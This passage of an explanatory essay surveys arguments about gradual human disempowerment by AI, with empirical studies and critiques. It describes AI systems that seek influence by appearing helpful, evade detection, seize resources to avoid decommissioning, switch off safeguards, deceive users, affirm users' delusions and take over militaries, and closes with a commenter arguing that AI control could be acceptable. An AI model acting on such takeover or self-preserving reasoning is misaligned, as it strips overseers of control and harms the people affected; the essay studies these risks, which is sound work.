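A defender of the theory can answer that being hard to replace protects people, and that an employer in Qatar can easily replace one foreign worker with another. This is a better version of the claim, and AI would threaten that protection by making nearly everyone easy to replace. But this version still doesn't explain why Qatar treats its citizens so well. Family ties, religion, the ruler's claim to legitimacy and fear of revolt probably all play a part, and some of these might survive automation. Yet Qatari citizens can't vote their ruler out,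 so they are a fair example of people who live well but have little say in how they are governed.

Oil revenue frees a government from depending on taxpayers, but every oil state has still needed human police, soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. AI might remove that need too. Oil states therefore show what happens when one tie between state and citizen weakens, but not when nearly all of them do.

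### How pressure in one system undoes defences in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the market, the state and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as helpful ones, though people usually expect the state to restrain the market and public opinion to restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to win favourable laws and favourable attitudes to smoking.

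"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that a sound defence of one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. This repairs the economic damage, but people now depend for their living on a government that doesn't depend on them for revenue. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help limit that power, but it would also give more control to anyone who can sway public opinion.

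A basic income could also set citizens against one another. Duvenaud compared recipients to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the rest. Each group would therefore have a motive to argue that another group's way of life deserves less support. He conceded to Wiblin that people might join together and win a larger payment for everyone.

The same links between systems could also help correct harm. Public anger has often forced governments to rein in companies, and tobacco companies eventually faced advertising bans and heavy taxes. To show that harm will outweigh correction, "Gradual Disempowerment" relies on a further claim that incentives in all the systems push the same way at once: companies want less regulation, states want to keep up with rivals, and individuals want convenience. This is plausible for the early stages, but less clear once large numbers of people start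 losing their income and can still vote.

### Measurements from 2026

Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on the 2025 paper, and Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go if they have satellite navigation.

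A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. Because it is seldom clear from a transcript what someone truly values, the ratings mostly concern potential for harm.

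The most common severe potential was for distorting beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. In these cases, Claude typically confirmed a user's belief that others were conspiring against them, or that they were a prophet or a divine being. Where the risk was to actions, Claude often wrote the exact messages for a user to send to a romantic partner. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action, such as regret over sending a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell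 the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period. The researchers could not identify the cause, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The same was true of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not of those in which they had acted against their values. This is a small instance of Christiano's problem, since a company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could be rewarding it for misleading people.

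The claim that private conversations with AI could lead to humans losing influence over society is an argument, not an empirical finding. The paper predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans in those teams defer to AI in ways that don't reflect their own values, and the teams win anyway because they are more efficient, then more and more important work will express values that nobody holds. The paper adds that the 2025 scenario could happen with or without this kind of disempowerment, so a low rate of it in chat transcripts is only weak evidence against the scenario.

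Workplace studies come closer to measuring delegation. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on more than twenty companies that an MIT working group studied in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where the companies used generative AI, workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor a customer's exchange with a bot. The researchers found no consistent effect on how much skill the work required. Companies also made very different choices about how to use the technology, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition forces them all to use it the same way. But these were early experiments, and companies that are slow to adopt AI may not lose out to competitors for years.

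Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warned in August 2026 that people supervising an AI agent may become careless when it repeatedly asks for approval, and may lose the skills they need to check its work, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

For now, many firms limit what AI can do. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) let AI agents look up information but not take actions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are not a random sample. Still, the invented city also lost its budget analysts through slower hiring, without dismissing any.

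None of these studies measures influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. Duvenaud said in 2025 that Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on an index of gradual disempowerment. A good index would make the theory easier to refute. If AI's share of output rose steeply for a decade while governments stayed as responsive to ordinary people as before, claim 3 would look much weaker.

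### What Duvenaud's 70–80% covers

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. The figure covers both gradual and sudden loss of control, although Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between the two. By doom he meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he values had been destroyed. People might be dead, or might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody runs.

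At least 60 percentage points of Duvenaud's estimate depend on his judgement about which futures are worth having. He expects competition to replace humanity with something better at growing, which he counts as doom even if the replacements are fairly interesting, partly because he and his family would be gone. If he thought a future of flourishing competitors was good in itself, his estimate would fall to 5% or 10%, mostly for the chance that a single stable power would take over and get its values wrong.

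The estimate is also personal, from someone who called himself an amateur in history and economics and said he hoped experts would do better. He also does not expect the slow process to finish. He thinks the most likely future is one in which society goes some way towards gradual disempowerment, and then AI developers fail at alignment or a much faster takeover cuts the process short.

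## Slow decline that ends in a sudden break

Duvenaud suspects that something faster would cut gradual disempowerment short. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a slow decline that ends suddenly. Stories of this kind have a turning point, but it comes late and is fatal because of the damage done in the years before it.

### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, job losses and surveillance, wears down society's ability to recover "until a triggering event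 causes unrecoverable collapse". Researchers usually class these disruptions as ethical or social risks, but Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to study them separately from existential risk.

She compares the two routes using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. The analysis follows a disturbance through four stages. Something goes wrong in one place, the effect spreads along the connections between parts, it grows as failures overload other parts or feed back on themselves, and past some threshold the whole system changes state. The failure of one power station, for example, can bring down an electrical grid.

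In the decisive case, a single superintelligence starts the process and can reach nearly every part of society, so nothing holds it back. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few institutions, which then weaken one another further. Kasirzadeh's graph of the accumulative case zigzags because society partly recovers from some setbacks while growing more fragile overall.

### The perfect storm

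Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for five groups of harms:

- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds. Deepfakes and misinformation make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity threats: Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell genuine documents, or messages from people they trust, from forgeries.
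- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: Democracies adopt the kind of mass monitoring once associated with authoritarian states, and people change their behaviour because somebody might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
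- Rights infringement: Constant data collection destroys privacy, and AI profiling singles people out unfairly.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors were tolerable in normal conditions, now make worse ones. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

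Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario's trigger, an attack on the power grids of three continents, would do terrible damage even to a healthy one. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the years of erosion contributed to the collapse. A blackout in a single region, which many countries have lived through, would have been a better test.

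It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. But the pandemic is only evidence that a crisis can spread. Most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same interconnection let countries share research and trade vaccines.

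Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios because society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse. This is slightly unfair, since her graph allows for partial recoveries and her citizens do resist surveillance. But their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely, so most of his objection stands. Jedlička also thinks a sudden break could come from people rather than machines. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause an upheaval before the technology exists.

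### Why there may be no warning

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as a model for accumulative risk. During decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could bring down many banks at once.

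Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that a serious AI accident might create the political will to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing for accumulative risks, because a system that is losing its resilience may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point. She recommends testing resilience directly, as central banks do when they assess how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that no single year of AI development would obviously cause alarm, and add that each year of use makes AI harder to remove.

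A toy calculation shows how much resilience a society could lose without noticing. Suppose each year brings one shock, whose size follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so large shocks are rare. Society collapses if the shock is larger than its resilience, R. The chance of collapse in any year is then e^(−R).

| Resilience (R) | Chance of collapse in a year | Chance of collapse within 50 years |
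|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |

A society whose resilience has fallen from 10 to 5 will probably still survive the next 50 years, and people could easily take this as proof that all is well. If resilience falls to 3, the fatal shock arrives after about 20 years on average. Preventing one shock would only delay the collapse until the next large one. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody rebuilds the lost resilience. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators made banks hold more capital.

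### The boiling frog

Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis a "boiling frog scenario". In the story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that slowly heats up, and dies.

Real frogs mostly behave differently. In *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, the physicist Christopher Baird (2012) writes that a frog tries to escape once the water gets uncomfortably hot, no matter how slowly it warms. A frog that lands in boiling water dies before it can jump. "No matter how slowly" may be too strong. In 1875 the German scientist Carl Fratscher heated water by about 0.002 °C a second, and in two of his experiments the frog stayed until it stopped breathing, more than two hours later. More recently, researchers in São Paulo heated bullfrogs somewhat faster in a dry container. All 15 of the normally hydrated frogs got out, but 8 of the 15 severely dehydrated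 ones stayed and died.

The dehydrated bullfrogs illustrate Kasirzadeh's hypothesis better than the frog in the story does, because they were already weakened when the heat came. The frog in the story is healthy and dies from the slow change itself, without any triggering event, so it would better suit Christiano's "whimper".

### Christiano's "bang"

Part II of *What failure looks like* also ends in a cascade of failures, but here some of the failing systems are trying to gain influence. Christiano worries about these influence-seeking systems, which tend to expand their own power, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wants influence has a good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Its score therefore won't distinguish it from a system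 that simply wants to help.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target, which suggests that influence-seeking would be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

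Influence-seeking would then be hard to get rid of. If developers favour AI systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. To detect influence-seeking systems, people have to understand more than those systems do. Once AI systems can outthink people, only other AI systems could do this, and they may be seeking influence too.

At first the influence-seeking AI systems make themselves useful, though occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop anyone from decommissioning it. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it may be expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them the expense is justified.

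Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. The influence-seekers then have less incentive to keep people happy, because what matters to them is how much they would control after a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock. This puts other systems in conditions unlike those of their training, so they fail too, and failures by frightened people add to the damage.

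The immediate damage might look much like any other breakdown of a complex system, but powerful influence-seeking systems would still be running afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. Christiano therefore has an explanation for why the collapse would be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's scenario lacks.

His account of the systems' incentives is easier to doubt. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police the others. They would have less reason to do so if they expected people to take their influence away. The systems also wouldn't need a joint plan to cause a collapse. After 1916, as China's central government lost its authority, many of its military commanders became warlords without agreeing to do so together.

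Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. Armies, police forces and government offices become so automated that control over them depends on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same system. Christiano thinks similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen if influence-seekers act legally, or by manipulation and deception.

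### A powder keg

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he says he used to expect something like Christiano's story, with AI systems scheming against people earlier on. He now thinks a catastrophe, if there is one, would probably be messier.

He assumes that developers learn to make roughly human-level AI behave well enough to be enormously useful, but don't learn how to make superintelligence safe. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none wants to pause. Their AI systems regularly try to deceive users or switch off safeguards, but people keep using them because the benefits are so large.

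Five dangers then grow at the same time: a war between states, misuse of AI to cause something like a pandemic, a company that no government can control, a country with a decisive advantage over all others, and an AI system that takes over. In Hobbhahn's story at least one of these happens, but he can't say which. Everyone behaves understandably under the pressure and blames somebody else. He compares the mood to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

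This story contains little slow erosion. It unfolds over a few years, and most people know that AI is transforming the world and that they have no say in it. It belongs with Kasirzadeh's because both describe a society so fragile that many different events could destroy it.

### Removing the late event

Without the cyberattack, Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 is unequal, frightened and closely watched, but it still has working governments and power grids, and people could still improve it. Another shock could replace the attack, but without any shock the story wouldn't meet her own definition of an accumulative catastrophe. Hobbhahn's story also needs a triggering event. Preventing one of his five dangers would still leave four others, but if all five were prevented, the result would be a few very tense years rather than a catastrophe.

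Christiano's story depends less on the shock, because people have already passed a point of no return by the time it arrives. Without the shock, the influence-seekers might go on being useful for decades while people believed that people were still in charge. In the quieter version, the army ignores the leaders' order, and the leaders discover that they had already lost control. If they had never given an order that the systems had reason to refuse, they might never have found out. The ignored order mainly reveals the earlier loss, while the violent collapse destroys much of what people still had.

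The gradual disempowerment account does not end in a sudden break. Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, but institutions break down in her hypothesis, while in their account institutions may keep functioning without people. The two ideas are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that lasts until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. However, its example comes from gradual disempowerment, with AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford basic needs, without any shock.

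The confusion matters because the two problems need different remedies. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, so that somebody notices damage building up across all of them. Backup power and manual controls would also make the collapse she describes less likely, and might help against the one Christiano describes. They would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which the power grid may work well but people have no influence over what it is used for.

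## The case that erosion would be overtaken, resisted or repaired

Slow erosion can end in catastrophe only if it continues for years, no faster disaster cuts it short, too few people resist to stop it, and nobody repairs the damage. Critics have challenged the last three assumptions.

### Would something faster happen first?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold each year, reaching nearly seven working weeks after one year and more than a year of full-time work after two. The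 tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers, so the figures may not carry over to running a ministry.

AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. METR studied this from inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researcher Tom Davidson nevertheless now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he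 did before, according to his *Updates from METR report* (2026). He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

All this suggests that slow erosion would be overtaken by a faster seizure of power. Councils replace staff as they retire, and ministries buy software on contracts that last for years, so if AI capable of seizing power exists in two or three years, most institutions will hardly have begun to drift. A takeover also needs much less adoption than erosion does. An AI system, or a few people who control one, could start from a single laboratory or army while the rest of society still used little AI.

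The best reply is that "gradual" means without a decisive event, not over many years. Mowshowitz made this point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, written soon after the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He compared the word to "slow takeoff", which AI researchers use for progress that is slow only by comparison with an overnight leap. He cited Benjamin Todd, who thought the process might take 5 to 10 years, and the researcher known as Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation was 1 to 5 years away. Davidad thought extinction would take longer, 10 to 20 years, because robotics is difficult. A company under pressure from automated rivals can dismiss its staff rather than wait for them to retire.

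The strength of this reply depends on how much faster AI progress would raise the chance of a takeover. Suppose that chance is 10% each year. Erosion that takes 20 years then has a 12% chance of finishing before a takeover (0.9^20), whereas erosion that takes 5 years has a 59% chance. But faster progress would probably make a takeover more likely too. If the yearly chance rises to 30%, even five-year erosion has only a 17% chance of finishing first, so the reply shows that erosion could finish before a takeover but not that it probably would.

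Erosion could do harm even if it were never completed, because a government that has already handed its payroll, police dispatch and army supplies to AI has fewer means of resisting a takeover.

Speeding up the story also makes it harder to explain why people wouldn't resist. People can get used to almost anything over thirty years, and those who remember doing the work themselves retire. If the change takes only five years, the people who lost their jobs are still around and know what happened to them.

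### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argued in August 2026 that people would resist, at least in some places. He criticises Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that worsens the risks, and makes the same criticism of the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, both reduce people to "relatively static onlookers" and leave out reactions that would slow the process, as when people who lost their jobs vote for a party that taxes the machines. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but assume that an AI-assisted security service would contain it.

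He describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. The most basic is interpretation. People react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If a company lays off 500 workers because of a bad investment and the public blames AI, the political effect is much the same as if AI had taken the jobs.

Beliefs can then lead people to organise (mobilisation) and others to organise against them (countermobilisation). Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose wages depend on AI companies, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals.

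His third mechanism is lock-in, where an early choice becomes very hard to undo. Britain settled a fight between incompatible railway gauges with an act of Parliament in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the same gauge standard in the United States. Decisions about whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or about what data to train it on, could shape AI for about as long as the choice of gauge has shaped railways.

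Countries will also diverge. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts the 2025 paper's claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". If even one large, rich region kept people capable of running its institutions, the others could borrow its officials and copy its methods. The usual objection is that a region that held back on AI would fall behind in wealth and weapons. That is a serious problem for a small country, but a large bloc might accept slower growth for a long time if it could still defend itself.

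The last pair of mechanisms is psychological. People become attached to whatever comforts them. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security while their mothers were away. But people also show reactance, an urge to win back a freedom they think someone is taking from them. Some children raised with AI carers might therefore grow up to defend AI and others to fight it.

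Several of these mechanisms could speed up erosion as easily as slow it down. Attachment turns people into loyalists, and lock-in is much of the reason erosion is hard to reverse. Jedlička accepts that outcomes are indeterminate and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. He shows that more outcomes are possible than the gradual accounts allow, but not that people would win.

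Jedlička's historical cases suggest when people might resist. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their trades. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed. The Swing rioters, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines from 1830, did somewhat better. Courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but in parts of southern England farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was "often short-lived". The revolts are good evidence that people resist, but not that resistance stops a technology.

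The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is his most successful case. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. But the writers won because the studios could not make their programmes without them. Kulveit and colleagues would predict this, since in their account people have influence as long as somebody needs their work. The Luddites were easier to replace and lost, even though the state still needed human soldiers to suppress them.

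Resistance therefore has the best chance early, when most people have lost little and have the least reason to take risks. Jedlička suggests that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which would get around this problem. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", as opposed to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms everything. The term covers only reactions to expected AI that are strong enough to redirect how it is built, used or governed, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. A forecast of disempowerment might then prove false because people would act on it while they still had bargaining power.

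Nobody can say how likely erosion is to be overtaken, resisted or repaired. Jedlička allows that people might ignore the warnings, that a takeover attempt could come regardless of public debate, and that erosion might go on for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He has not developed his mechanisms into a method for judging which future is more probable. Even so, a slow-erosion story should now explain why the people in it fail to stop the erosion.

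### Would aligned AI and its owners put things right?

Resistance may be unnecessary if the people in charge can see the danger and have good reasons to avoid it. Davidson argued this in August 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after spending a couple of days on the paper.

He argues first that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own companies, land and shares, and capable AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, their makers can copy them until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, which leaves the AI systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax the wages. The owners' spending would then continue to shape what the economy produces and which culture succeeds.

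The leaders of states and AI companies would also have truthful AI assistants, cleverer than any human adviser, that would warn them if their decisions were leading them to lose power. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree on a remedy, and the change would be gradual enough to give them time to study it. Davidson therefore thinks gradual disempowerment either needs misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people in control. He guessed that a future in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI was a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

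A long comment on the 2025 paper had already made a related case. The critic thought three conditions were likely to hold: AI systems would not tell outrageous lies or tamper with measurements, they would not gain strong property rights before people were confident in the systems' values, and no all-consuming war would break out. Owners, politicians and consumers could then all see what was happening and change course. The critic could not think of a concrete story in which shareholders lost their purchasing power, and asked for one.

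One of the paper's authors replied that things could still go wrong even if the first and third conditions held. Companies do much of their harm without telling outright lies. If a chief executive sees that the company is damaging the world because all its competitors are doing the same, they can close a department but can't change the industry. The author expected the condition about rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, as competition pushed people to let AI make more decisions.

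A simple game shows why good advice may not be enough. Two rival companies each choose between keeping people in charge and handing over to AI. Each scores 3 if both keep people in charge and 2 if both hand over. If only one hands over, it scores 4 and its rival scores 1. An honest adviser has to tell each company that it will do better by handing over, whatever the other does. Both follow this advice, and each scores 2 instead of 3.

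Davidson's answer is that the same few players would meet again and again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that a company which sees its rival hand over will do so in every later round. Keeping to the agreement then pays at least as well as breaking it if

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is at least 1/2. Cooperation is quite easy to sustain if the rivals expect to go on competing and can see what the other is doing. It fails if one round of cheating gives a permanent lead, and rapid AI progress makes that more likely. It can also fail if cheating is hard to detect. Davidson raises this problem himself when he tries to improve the argument he is criticising. One country's AI can't confirm that another's is trustworthy without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country won't permit for fear of giving away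 secrets.

He also suggests that the truthful advisers might never become available. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome things, and officials might choose AI that justifies what they were already doing. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still doubted that it was a large threat, partly because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may extend to other areas. Another commenter asked why political leaders who can already get good advice so often choose bad advisers. Davidson replied that advisers would be more likely to give too little warning of a disappointing future than of everybody's death.

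One answer to the point about money, apparently Jan Kulveit's, judging by the thread, is that ownership is only worth something if a state enforces it, so people who live on capital depend more on the state than people who can also work. A worker who loses all their savings can get another job, but a pensioner who loses a pension can't. People can also own things in name only. Britain still collects customs duties on the king's behalf, though the king no longer decides how to spend them.

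Another commenter objected that the loss of royal power looks more like a series of takeovers than a quiet drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. This reading suggests that powerful people defend their position when they see it slipping, but that they can still lose it.

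Davidson's objection works best against the claim that everybody, including the richest owners, would lose control. He agrees that the 2025 paper describes a plausible way for power to concentrate among a few owners without anyone plotting to seize it. For a family that lives on wages, the point of no return could come at the same time whether machines or those owners make the decisions afterwards.

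Waiting until the problems appear, as Davidson suggests, also carries the risk that people will first take steps they can't undo, such as making very capable AI generally available. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, as a fallback, but those steps may have ruled out the best answers by the time anyone asks.

### Could AI quietly change what people want?

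Kulveit also argued, in reply to Davidson, that consumers don't have fixed preferences. Culture forms much of what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence the people who pay for it. If AI could slowly change people's opinions without their noticing, owners and voters might stop wanting to keep control.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one form of such influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

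Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Even if the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, which the experiment did not test, it would take about 85 weeks to match one open conversation.

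The result counts against the idea that a chatbot could steer a population with hints. It also fits other research on how AI persuades. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that across nearly 19,000 conversations, AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could supply more information more quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A chatbot has little room to use that advantage in an aside during a conversation about something else.

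*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of mass persuasion by AI outside experiments, although any political campaign can now use the technology. Part of the explanation, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Experiments that assign people to do so therefore probably overstate the danger to democracy.

People may, however, start such conversations themselves by asking a chatbot what to think, and they may be less guarded when they do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded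 more. Opinions about exercise are easier to change than opinions about politics, but the same reluctance to argue could matter when someone asks a chatbot for advice on how to vote.

The stealth experiment also compared one group of chatbot users with another. If using any chatbot makes people more willing to let it decide things for them, that effect would appear in every group and cancel out. That effect is closer to what the gradual accounts describe, in which people give up decisions because the help is good and the chatbot agrees with them, without anyone secretly persuading them to. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people for years, include some who use no chatbot, and record which decisions people hand over as well as what they think about a policy.

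## The case that handing over control need not be a catastrophe

A slow-erosion story is a catastrophe only if it ends badly, and some people doubt that a world humans no longer control must be bad. Most of Duvenaud's estimate of doom, for example, depends on this question.

In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander distinguished successionism from handoverism, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even if human interests suffer. Handoverists put human interests first, but think putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. The philosopher Émile Torres objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to replace our species,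 as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves.

### A civilisation of AIs

In a comment on the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one reader argued that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but few people regard that as a disaster, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people gained. AI systems might likewise grow powerful while trading with people in ways that benefit both.

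The AI systems may also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. The commenter found it arbitrary to draw a line between biological and silicon minds, and much more plausible to draw one between minds that can feel and minds that can't. We let children grow up and pursue their own goals if they do so peacefully and lawfully, and the commenter would give AI the same freedom.

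Another reader asked what people would have left to trade. The commenter answered that they would have property, as retirees do, and that the law would protect it. The commenter added that any one of us is helpless against the rest of society combined, yet few of us live in fear of it. The reader replied that dolphins could not have kept people out of their habitat by passing a law, and also asked what would happen if AI systems earned better returns on their capital than people did.

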